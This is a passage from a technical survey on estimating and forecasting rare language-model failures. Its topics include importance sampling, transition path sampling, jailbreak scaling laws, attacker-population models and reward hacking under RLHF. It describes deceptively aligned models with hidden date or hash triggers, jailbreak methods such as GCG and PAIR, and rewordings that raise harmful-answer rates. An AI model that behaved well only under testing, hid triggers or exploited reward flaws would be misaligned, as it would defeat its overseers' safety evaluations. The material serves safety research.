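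Models that respond to hidden cues are a more worrying case. Wu and Hilton are interested in *deceptive alignment*, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is still in training and behaves well only while it is. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt mentions a date after 1 January 2030. Testers in 2026 could sample a billion ordinary prompts without seeing a failure, and their estimate of the failure rate would be right for that year's traffic.

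An attack might not reveal anything either. If the network responds only to the complete date, changing one digit has no effect until the whole date is right, and the gradient is close to zero almost everywhere. A tester who suspected dates could try a few hundred of them. But if the cue were any passage with a particular SHA-256 hash, finding one would be as hard as reversing SHA-256, while whoever planted the cue could still use it at any time.

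Wu and Hilton suggest estimating how likely such a model is to behave catastrophically on a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. The definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that the model could never meet it by accident, because otherwise ordinary mistakes would dominate the estimate. The result would indicate whether the model has a dangerous failure at all, but it would be a poor measure of how often users would encounter one.

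None of the estimators described so far could do this. The importance samplers would have to find the cue. QLD and GA-AMLS model the network's activations on ordinary prompts, so if the part of the network that recognizes the cue stays inactive on all 65,536 of them, these methods have nothing to extrapolate from. An estimator would have to work from the network's weights. Parulekar and Liu point to a 2026 method by Wilson Wu, Hilton and colleagues that calculates such probabilities without sampling, but it works only for wide networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, and trained language models are much less orderly.

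Even a perfect estimate under the natural distribution would be misleading in this case. Protecting the cue with a hash lowers the log-probability of an accidental failure by 177 nats, but someone who knows the cue can cause the failure with one prompt.

Developers could also use a good estimator in training, by training a model to lower its estimated failure probability as they would any other loss. With an importance sampler, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the estimate depends on the failing prompts the sampler found. An estimate that doesn't depend on finding failures could, in principle, help remove failures that nobody has seen.

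### Rare stories from one prompt

When the prompt is fixed, the failure set consists of answers, and the natural distribution is the model's own distribution over answers. This makes one part of the problem much easier, because testers can use the model to compute the exact probability of any answer and don't have to guess what users type.

Dorman and Gillman studied TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They gave it the opening of a story about a rhinoceros and let it write 100 more tokens. Failure here meant text too hard for children, as measured by a standard formula:

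$$\text{readability index} = 4.71\,\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43.$$

An index of 1 suits a child of five or six, and 14 suits a university student.

To reach rare stories, they used *transition path sampling*, a method from computational chemistry for studying rare events such as reactions. The sampler starts with a complete story, cuts it at some point, and has the model write a new ending. It then decides whether to keep the new version. To sample from the tilted distribution $e^{k f(x)}p(x)$, where $f$ is the readability index, it can accept a new story of the same length with probability

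$$\min\!\left(1,\; e^{k\,(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})}\right).$$

The model's probabilities cancel in the acceptance ratio because the model generated the new ending. With $k=1$, a new story that is one point easier to read than the current one is accepted 37 percent of the time, and a harder one is always accepted.

Dorman and Gillman increased the tilt in ten steps toward hard text and ten toward easy text. They combined all the samples with 200,000 ordinary stories and reweighted them to recover the natural distribution. For comparison, they generated 4.2 million stories directly, using about the same number of tokens. Direct sampling found few or no stories at the extremes, while the tilted samples gave estimates for densities several orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could measure. When they compared full runs with runs half as long, some of the most extreme estimates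 changed by nearly their own size, so those estimates are reliable only to about a factor of ten.

In the bulk of the stories, harder text was somewhat less probable. But at the extreme, the sampler found stories that were much harder than the training data and still quite probable under the model. In one of them, the rhinoceros has a friend whose name starts "Trururu", and the syllable "ru" later repeats more than fifty times, though one would expect the hardest stories to contain long words and complicated sentences.

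Repetition can raise the index a lot without making a story much less likely. In a story of 60 words, adding 100 letters to a single word raises the index by 7.9 points. After a few repeats, the model gives a high probability to the next one. If that probability is 95 percent, fifty more repeats lower the story's log-probability by only 2.6 nats. No human author would write a story this way, so someone trying to imagine how the model's stories might become hard to read would probably never think of it.

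After seeing the pattern, Dorman and Gillman proposed using it as an early warning. A program can count repeated tokens while the model is still writing, but the readability index needs complete sentences. The example also shows how much the results depend on the definition of failure, since the formula scores this text as advanced reading and a person would call it gibberish.

### Harmful answers from safety-trained models

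Asking a model the same question many times shows why better estimates of harmful answers are needed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse them. They compared each model's most predictable answer with 10,000 random ones, using another language model to judge harm.

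| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself put 63 percent of the requests in that column. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Still, when harm is this rare, a small error rate can account for much of the apparent harm.

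Angell and colleagues estimate the rates by sampling from an unsafe version of the same model. They build it with *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the network's activations. The vector is the average difference between activations on safe and unsafe examples. They can also blend in the original model's probabilities, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Switching makes sense if a model that has started to comply tends to continue, as GCG's designers also expected. They then reweight the answers to estimate the original model's rate.

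*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, by Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), retrains the model's weights to make the failure common. The training rewards a signal that tends to rise as the failure gets closer, and penalizes KL divergence from the original model. The penalty gets stronger when a few samples start to dominate the weighted average. Unlike steering, this method doesn't need any examples of the failure to start.

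*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that leaves the model unchanged. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at set points to group them by how promising they look from the network's internal activity. It then copies answers in sparse groups and thins out crowded groups, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

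Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers look promising, one in 1,000 promising answers ends in harm, and no other answers do. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000, so 1,000 ordinary samples would contain 0.01 failures on average. If the method instead continues 500 copies of promising answers and 500 of the rest, it would find 0.5 failures on average, each with a weight of 0.00002. Partial progress makes failures easier to find, as it did for the attacker in the hundred-decision example, and adding up the weights of the failures gives an estimate of the natural rate.

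| | Samples come from | Reported gain over plain sampling | Failures it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | a steered version of the model | 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for example 500 at about $10^{-4}$ | kinds of harm that steering doesn't bring out |
| Yang and colleagues | a copy with retrained weights | over 800 times less computing on average, at $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ | ones its training signal overlooks |
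| Dorman and Gillman | a random walk through complete answers | much rarer events for the same number of tokens | ones far from any answer the walk has reached |
| Liu and colleagues | the original model, with promising partial answers copied | better efficiency and reliability on safety tasks | ones that give no early sign |

The gains aren't directly comparable because the failures differ. Yang and colleagues' largest gain is for a very simple event, a chosen token appearing somewhere in the answer, which they picked because they could check the results. At each step of an ordinary answer, the model gives the probability that the chosen token comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears gives an unbiased estimate of how often it occurs, even if it never appears in a sample. This is a practical version of the hash example. Nobody has a similar shortcut for harmful advice,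 so it isn't clear how much of the 800-fold gain would carry over.

Yang and colleagues also tried transition path sampling on events with known probabilities and report that it found none with a probability below about $10^{-5}$. They attribute this to the method's small steps, which have trouble reaching failures that are isolated from each other. A readability score can show whether each step moves closer to the target, but many safety failures may have no comparable measure of progress.

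### When an estimator finds the wrong failures

An estimator can make failures common and still get the probability wrong. Yang and colleagues show why by splitting the variance of an importance-sampling estimate into two parts. If $\mu$ is the true probability, $N$ the number of samples and $r$ the share of samples that fail, the variance is

$$\frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

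The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the failures in the sample distribution depart from their natural proportions, and is zero when they match. The ideal distribution to sample from is therefore the natural distribution conditioned on failure, which consists of typical failures. An attacker wants a high $r$ and has no reason to care about $\chi^2$.

Suppose a model fails once in a million answers, and 90 percent of those failures are of kind A and 10 percent of kind B. A tester builds an unsafe copy that produces kind B half the time and kind A only once in a million. In 1,000 samples from the copy, the tester will almost certainly see about 500 failures of kind B and none of kind A. The resulting estimate of the original model's failure rate will be about one in ten million, which is ten times too low. Nothing in the data will look wrong, because all the observed failures have similar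 weights.

In about one in 1,000 such experiments, a failure of kind A will turn up with a very large weight, and the estimate will be about 900 times too high. The method is unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates, but a single run will probably give an underestimate. Yang and colleagues' penalty keeps the samples from concentrating too much, but they acknowledge that it can't recover failures that the training signal leaves out.

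Weighted ensemble sampling doesn't need a special distribution for each kind of failure. Its samples come from the original model, so testers can reuse them if they change the definition of harm. But the method depends on early signs that an answer will become harmful. If an answer turns harmful only in its last sentence, and nothing in the earlier activations predicts this, copying partial answers will help little.

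Access also limits who can use these methods. Steering and retraining require the model's weights, and Liu and colleagues' method uses its internal activity. Transition path sampling needs only completions, so outsiders could use it through an ordinary interface if it lets them have the model continue a half-finished answer.

The failure rate can also differ greatly between two wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. They estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19 percent of the time when asked, in one of the rewrites, how such beliefs can be "most potently spread".

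The estimate for the original wording is uncertain because even 10,000 plain samples couldn't confirm a rate that low. Plain sampling did confirm that the riskiest rewrites produce harmful answers in far fewer samples. Rewording the question reduced the improbability of harm from 13.9 nats to 1.7. An attacker can easily reword a question this way, and ordinary users will do it by accident, so a developer who wants a failure rate for real traffic has to estimate it over many queries.

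## Language models in mass use

If a language model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million and receives a million queries a day, it gives one harmful answer a day on average. Angell and colleagues use this example to show why rare failures matter, since people now send language models billions of queries a day. Failures too rare to show up in testing therefore occur regularly in public use, as Dorman and Gillman also stress.

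A rare failure can become common when a model is used at high volume. Parulekar and Liu point to another cause, a change in what people send, which attackers can bring about deliberately with jailbreaks. A popular chatbot faces both because its users include attackers as well as ordinary people.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small set of test queries to predict how a model would behave on a much larger set. They started from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behavior in question, which is also what the single-prompt estimators calculate. This probability is informative even if every answer in the test was safe, because a query that elicits the behavior once in 1,000 tries is more likely to elicit it in mass use than one that does so once in a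 billion.

They forecast three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries. The *behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i).$$

The aggregate risk can be high even if the worst-query risk is low. If each of a million queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the worst-query risk is also one in 100,000, but the chance of at least one failure is 99.995 percent.

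All three quantities depend on the rare queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Define $Q(n)$ so that one query in $n$ has an elicitation probability above it. With 900 test queries, a developer can estimate $Q(100)$ directly but has to extrapolate to $Q(90{,}000)$.

### A straight line in the tail

The extrapolation uses a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Since $-\ln p$ is the behavior's improbability in nats, a higher score means fewer nats. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, the method assumes that for high scores

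$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. Setting $S = 1/n$ and converting the score back to a probability gives

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\, n^{-1/|a|}.$$

The improbability of the behavior at the worst query, measured in nats, falls as a power of the number of queries. If it is 20 nats at the worst of 100 queries and 15 at the worst of 1,000, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.75. The forecast is therefore 11.3 nats for 10,000 queries and 8.4 for 100,000. The worst-query risk would rise from two in a billion for 100 queries to about one in 5,000 for 100,000.

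The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw approaches one of three types. One of these is the *Gumbel distribution*, for which

$$P(\text{largest} \le x) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\big).$$

When $x$ is large, the probability that a Gumbel variable with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$ exceeds $x$ is close to $e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$, so its logarithm is nearly linear in $x$. If the highest score in a large batch of queries follows this distribution, the log-probability that a single query's score exceeds $x$ is also nearly linear for large $x$, with the same slope.

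Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution by analogy with training, where a language model's prediction error falls roughly as a power of the computing used. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimization. This analogy makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the tail isn't straight for several common distributions, including the Gaussian. The largest of many Gaussian draws approaches a Gumbel distribution, but the line keeps bending slightly, and the error can build up over a long extrapolation.

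### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without refusal training write 100,000 queries asking for harmful information. They split the queries into small test sets and large simulated deployments. In most experiments, they tested for one fixed harmful sentence, because they could compute its probability without sampling any answers.

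They drew the line through only the ten highest scores in each test set. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which is the same as assuming the nats follow a log-normal distribution. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Straight-line tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
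| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

In extrapolations from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. The errors in the other 14 percent must have been large, because the average error in nearly the same setting, with 1,000 test queries, was 1.2 powers of ten. Even if every forecast in the 86 percent had been off by a full factor of ten, the others would have had to miss by a factor of about 300 on average to produce an average error that high.

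The direction of the errors also matters, since an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk 34 percent of the time, and the log-normal baseline did so 72 percent of the time. The baseline relies mostly on ordinary queries, which contain little information about the extreme ones.

Defining failure as producing one fixed sentence is narrow, because a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for a key term. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 powers of ten, although these probabilities were higher to begin with. The researchers also tested failures that need no attacker. They gave a model 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that a business might write for its chatbot. They forecast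 how likely the worst prompt was to make the model choose a power-seeking or similar option in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with direct estimates of how often each query gets a harmful answer. They used 30 percent of their 7,725 reworded queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in the other 70 percent, and the forecasts were fairly reliable. However, they split the queries at random, so rewordings of the same request usually appeared in both groups. The test therefore covered new wordings of familiar requests, and it extrapolated to a set little more than twice as large.

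### When the attackers change

All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues say that their attackers are non-adaptive. After 900 prompts from a generator have failed to break a model, their method can predict whether 90,000 prompts from the same generator will break it, but it can't predict what an attacker will do after noticing that the generator doesn't work.

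They also discuss the alternative of optimizing for failures during testing. They think an optimizer may find failures too rare to come up in practice, and may also miss real ones by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck. GCG's suffixes, at around 229 nats, would be false alarms if nobody were attacking, but their low probability in ordinary use is no reason to ignore them if somebody is.

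Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, and defined a failure as an answer that begins with an offensive word. They extrapolated from small test sets to larger ones for eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for all eleven. Nobody had optimized these prompts against the models, so the method can underestimate risk even without an adaptive attacker.

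Rare kinds of input are a particular problem because a small test set may contain none of them. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and sent it prompts meant to extract the password. The attack algorithm GCG had optimized 0.32 percent of these prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing no optimized prompts, while a deployment of 891 has a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line through its scores describes only the ordinary attempts, however well it fits.

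The proposed remedy is to train the model until its worst failures lie on the forecast line. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the password much harder to extract. But the training used optimized prompts of the same kind as the test, so it gives no assurance about kinds of attack the developer has never sampled.

### Many tries at one request

Jones and colleagues' forecasts concern many different queries, but an attacker often has a single request and keeps sending it until the model complies. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) studied how the chance of success grows with the number of answers $k$. They found that the chance that all $k$ answers are safe falls as a power of $k$ without an optimized prompt, but can fall exponentially with one.

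If each answer to a request is safe with probability $P$, then $k$ independent answers are all safe with probability $P^k$, which falls exponentially as $k$ grows. The power law appears only in the average over requests, $E[P^k]$, because $P$ differs between them. Requests that fail easily soon add almost nothing to this average, so it depends more and more on the safest requests.

Suppose first that some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, and that the share with a failure probability below a small number $\varepsilon$ is about $c\,\varepsilon^{\nu}$. After $k$ tries, the requests still standing are mostly those with a failure probability below about $1/k$. Their share is about $c\,k^{-\nu}$, and the full calculation changes only the constant:

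$$E[P^k] \approx c\,\Gamma(\nu+1)\,k^{-\nu},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

Now suppose that an optimized prompt gives even the safest request some minimum chance of failing. $P$ can then never exceed a limit below 1, written $e^{-\mu}$. Every term in the average contains at least one factor of $e^{-\mu}$ per try, so

$$E[P^k] \approx c\,\Gamma(\nu+1)\,k^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu k}.$$

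Two simple cases show how much the minimum failure probability matters. In one, the failure probabilities of different requests are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and in the other, from 0.01 to 1.

| Answers per request | Requests still unbroken, no minimum | Requests still unbroken, 1% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.000004% |

With one answer per request, the two cases fail 50 and 50.5 percent of the time. A safety test that samples one answer per request would hardly detect this difference, but after 1,000 answers it grows to a factor of 23,000.

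Halder and colleagues report both patterns in experiments on Llama and OLMo models, using prompts from GCG and AutoDAN. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct clearly departed from the power law, while a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, followed it. They conclude that the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training determines which law applies.

This fits *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, which tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that attacks succeed much less often once the target is more capable than the attacker. The stronger model's result may also have a simpler explanation. GCG needs a model's gradients, which outsiders can't compute for OpenAI's closed models, so a GCG prompt used on one of them would have to be found using another model, which would probably make it less effective.

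### Is the exponential real?

A power law would let a tester predict an attacker's success from a small number of tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. This leads to the same power law, with an exponent $\alpha$ in place of $\nu$. If a share $u_n$ of requests survives $n$ tries, the share that survives $N$ tries is

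$$u_N \approx u_n \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 30 percent of requests survive 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, about 12 percent should survive 1,000. In their tests, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on the first 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text worked less often on the first try than prompts from a specially trained model, but more often by the fifteenth. They caution that the fitted numbers apply only to the requests and the attack they tested.

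Biroli (2026) disputes both laws in *Escaping Alignment*. The experiments tried each harmful request up to 10,000 times, adding fresh random noise each time. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries, so a power law fitted to the early tries overestimated how many requests would keep failing. A log-normal distribution of success rates fitted better than a Beta distribution because it has fewer requests with extremely low success rates.

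Biroli attributes the exponential to the fact that every finite test set has a safest request. Even if requests in general can be arbitrarily safe, the safest of 400 has some definite failure probability $q$. Once the number of tries exceeds about $1/q$, that request accounts for most of what survives, and the curve must become exponential. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets, this change came later in larger subsets, as the explanation predicts.

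Biroli didn't use optimized prompts, so the result doesn't directly refute Halder and colleagues. An optimized prompt would raise the failure probability of the safest request in the set, making the turn come earlier and producing a curve much like theirs. To separate the explanations, researchers could repeat the optimized attack with many more requests. If the turn came later, the exponential would be due to the size of the test set, but if it stayed in place, the attack would have given every request a minimum chance of failing. Under either explanation, the attack helps an attacker with the requests already in the set.

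The measured rates also depend heavily on the judge. People who checked a sample of the answers agreed with only 14 percent of the main judge's verdicts of harm, compared with 79 percent of a stricter judge's. The exponent drifted upward under both judges.

Biroli also compared sampling the same noisy version of a request again with making a new version. Both are equally useful for the first few tries, but repeats become less useful after roughly 2 to 15, based on the fitted values for the four safety-trained models. So an attacker who keeps resending a failed prompt wastes most of the effort.

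### A population with some attackers

These laws describe what happens once somebody attacks, and a company also needs to know how many of its users do. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, model a population of users in which a fraction $\eta$ are attackers. They estimate the rate of jailbreaks at each turn of a conversation as

$$P(\text{jailbreak}) \approx \eta \times P(\text{jailbreak} \mid \text{attacker}).$$

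The attackers use PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to another model's replies. On each turn, PAIR succeeded in 5 to 25 percent of attempts against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the rate of successful attacks per turn across all users is 5 to 25 in 100,000.

Wang and colleagues estimate such rates with *subset simulation*, a staged method like Parulekar and Liu's that keeps a tenth of the samples at each stage. Five stages reach a rate of one in 100,000 with about 100,000 samples in total, whereas plain sampling would need around ten million for a good estimate.

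The method needs a score for how close a conversation is to a jailbreak. They take it from the internal activity of Llama Guard, a model that judges whether text is safe, by measuring each conversation's position along the direction in which that activity varies most. A high score isn't the same as a jailbreak, so they correct for the difference with labeled examples:

$$P(\text{jailbreak}) = P(\text{high score}) \times \frac{\text{share of high scores that are jailbreaks}}{\text{share of jailbreaks with high scores}}.$$

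If 2 in 10,000 conversations score high, 60 percent of those are jailbreaks, and 75 percent of all jailbreaks score high, the estimated jailbreak rate is 1.6 in 10,000 conversations.

Harmless conversations must almost never score high. If ordinary users outnumber attackers 1,000 to one, and an ordinary conversation scores high just a thousandth as often as an attack does, these false positives double the estimate.

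The estimates differed from reference values by 2.6 percent on average. The reference values had an uncertainty of about 28 percent, so the true accuracy could be worse. Wang and colleagues calculated the reference values by multiplying the measured attack rate by $\eta$. The agreement therefore supports the sampling method, but doesn't show that real users behave like this population.

The estimates also became less accurate when the attack changed. Applying the correction from PAIR to GCG-style attacks gave an estimate about 42 percent too low. A new correction reduced the error to 2.9 percent, but a company could make that adjustment only after collecting and labeling examples of the new attack.

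### One attack in ten million

SCARCE treats accidental failures by ordinary users as negligible. To see when that is reasonable, let ordinary queries fail with probability $p_0$ and attacks with probability $a$. The overall failure rate is

$$(1-\eta)\,p_0 + \eta\,a,$$

with $\eta$ now the attackers' share of queries. Attackers cause most failures once $\eta$ exceeds about $p_0/a$. If ordinary queries fail once in $10^8$ and attacks succeed once in 10, that happens at one attack in $10^7$ queries. For a service that receives a billion queries a day, the numbers are:

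| Attackers' share of queries | Attacks per day | Failures from attacks | Failures from ordinary use | Attackers' share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in $10^8$ | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in $10^7$ | 100 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in $10^6$ | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 99.99% |

One person with a simple script could make a hundred attacks a day. The developer gains most by reducing accidental failures when there are fewer attacks than that, but when there are more, making accidental failures ten times rarer barely changes the total. In the last row, it would prevent nine of the 100,010 daily failures.

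A test on ordinary traffic could easily miss this. Suppose attackers send one query in a million, and a developer tests the model on a million randomly chosen queries. The sample has a 37 percent chance of containing no attack and a 90 percent chance of containing no failure. A forecast based on the scores of the non-attack queries might predict accidental failures very well, but these make up only 9 percent of the failures in use.

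The formula also treats $\eta$ as fixed, but attackers may respond to a better defense by trying more often. If each attacker continues until one attempt works, cutting the success rate from one in 10 to one in 1,000 makes them send 100 times as many queries, but they still get the same number of harmful answers. The defense prevents harm only if some attackers give up, run out of money or get caught first.

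Counting failures also treats them all as equally harmful. An ordinary user who gets a dangerous answer by accident will probably ignore it, but an attacker asks for it in order to use it.

### When attackers share what works

Suppose a developer has reduced attackers' success rate to one try in 10,000, and one query in a million is an attack. Attacks then cause one failure per $10^{10}$ queries, or about 1 percent of all failures if ordinary use still causes one per $10^8$. Then an attacker finds a prompt that works half the time and posts it online. People who would never have searched for a jailbreak start using it, and attacks rise to one query in 100,000. Attacks now cause five failures per million queries, 50,000 times as many as before. The total failure rate rises about 500-fold, although neither the model nor its ordinary users have changed.

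Finding a prompt that makes a model fail might take one person 10,000 tries, but others can then reuse it. The scaling laws for repeated tries assume that each attacker starts afresh and that each answer is an independent draw. These assumptions don't hold when people share the prompts that worked and drop the rest.

The change in traffic can be very small on average. If the copied 216-nat string from the earlier example grows to one query in 100,000, the KL divergence between the new traffic and the old is only about 0.002 nats per query. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that, however small the KL divergence between test and deployment queries, the gap between the worst test score and the worst deployment score can be arbitrarily large once there are enough queries.

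A shared jailbreak can also be an ordinary rewording of a request rather than a strange string. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, the most effective rewording of one request raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers from about one in seven million to one in 700. Someone who found such a wording by luck could share it in a single sentence.

Sharing a prompt also helps the developer, because thousands of exact copies are easy to notice. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which would jump suddenly when a working jailbreak arrived. Detection is harder if people share a technique and each write their own version of the prompt. A quick response matters in either case. At a billion queries a day, the shared prompt in the example causes 5,000 failures a day until the developer blocks it, while ordinary use causes 10.

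## Systems that optimize a reward

Training can select failures without any attacker. When developers use reinforcement learning on a language model, called the *policy*, a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more common. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the score comes from a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. For coding tasks, the score often comes from automatic tests. If the scoring has a flaw, training also makes answers that exploit it more common. Earning a high score this way is called *reward hacking*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites a program that got a high score in a boat-racing video game without completing the course.

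The adversary that beat KataGo was trained only to win, so it could use any move, however improbable. RLHF usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting policy, which reduces the reward for behavior that policy was unlikely to produce.

### The price of a nat

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the starting policy gives answer $x$, and $r(x)$ the answer's reward. The developer looks for a new policy $q$ that maximizes

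$$E_q[r] - T\,D(q\|p),$$

where $T$ is the price of one nat in points of reward. To solve this, define

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = E_p\big[e^{r/T}\big].$$

Then $\ln(q/q^*) = \ln(q/p) - r/T + \ln Z$. Averaging over $q$, multiplying by $T$ and rearranging gives

$$E_q[r] - T\,D(q\|p) = T\ln Z - T\,D(q\|q^*).$$

The term $T \ln Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, and $D(q\|q^*)$ is zero when $q = q^*$ and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $q^*$, the starting policy tilted by the reward. Dorman and Gillman point out that RLHF shares this objective with rare-event sampling.

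Any other policy with the same average reward as the penalized optimum must have a larger KL divergence from the starting policy, since otherwise it would do at least as well on the objective. So the penalized optimum reaches its reward in the least improbable way. By Gibbs conditioning, its answers look like the starting policy's answers would if a very large number of them happened to average that reward. The KL divergence equals the rate function at that average.

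If answers earn 1 point for using a certain trick and nothing otherwise, and the starting policy uses the trick 10 percent of the time, then at $T = 0.455$ the tilt multiplies the odds of the trick by 9. Half of the answers then use it, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.511 nats. These are the same numbers as in the hundred-decision example, with a reward in place of bad luck.

If the trick's natural probability is one in a million, or 13.8 nats, it appears in more than half of the answers once its reward advantage exceeds $13.8\,T$. With an advantage of 1 point, lowering the penalty $T$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the trick's share of answers from 2 percent to 99.8 percent, so a modest change in the penalty can turn a rare failure into the normal behavior.

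Tricks that earn the same reward keep the relative frequencies they had in the starting policy, because the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. A developer could sample the starting policy and look at its highest-scoring answers to see which tricks training would favor. This works only if training gets close to the optimum and the tricks are common enough to appear in the sample.

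### Keeping the best of *n* answers

Developers can also select answers without training, by drawing $n$ of them and keeping the one with the highest reward. An answer $x$ can be kept only if it is among the $n$ draws, so its probability of being kept, $q(x)$, is at most $n\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is its probability on a single draw. The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ is therefore at most $\ln n$.

The exact cost is slightly lower. If no two answers tie, let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that score below the winner. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of $n$ it has density $n u^{n-1}$. Therefore

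$$D = E[\ln(n u^{n-1})] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Picking the best of 100 samples has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats from the original policy, and picking the best of a million has 12.8. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The tilted policy averages 2.69 at the same divergence, so best-of-$n$ is close to the least improbable way of reaching a given average reward.

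Best-of-100 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to at most one in 10,000, however high it scores. A trained policy with the same KL divergence could produce that failure in 31 percent of its answers, because KL divergence limits only the average of $\ln(q/p)$, while best-of-$n$ limits its largest value.

### When the reward is partly wrong

The measured reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the answer's true value and $X$ is the scorer's error. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent standard normal variables under the starting policy. The tilt's weight is the product of $e^{V/T}$ and $e^{X/T}$, so it acts on each variable separately. Multiplying a standard normal density by $e^{v/T}$ just moves its average from 0 to $1/T$.

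Value and error therefore rise equally. At $T = 0.5$, each averages 2, the measured reward averages 4, and the KL divergence is 4 nats. The answers do improve, but only by half as much as the score indicates. If the error had three times the standard deviation of the value, 90 percent of the apparent gain would be error, but the true value would still rise to 2.

Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version for *light-tailed* distributions, in which the probability of extreme values shrinks at least exponentially. If the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

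### One very large error

The penalty gives no such protection when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Take an error for which $P(X > M)$ is about $M^{-2}$ when $M$ is large. Construct a new policy that puts a share $w = 1/(\ln M)^2$ of its answers in the region where the error exceeds $M$, and otherwise leaves the natural proportions alone. Its KL divergence is roughly

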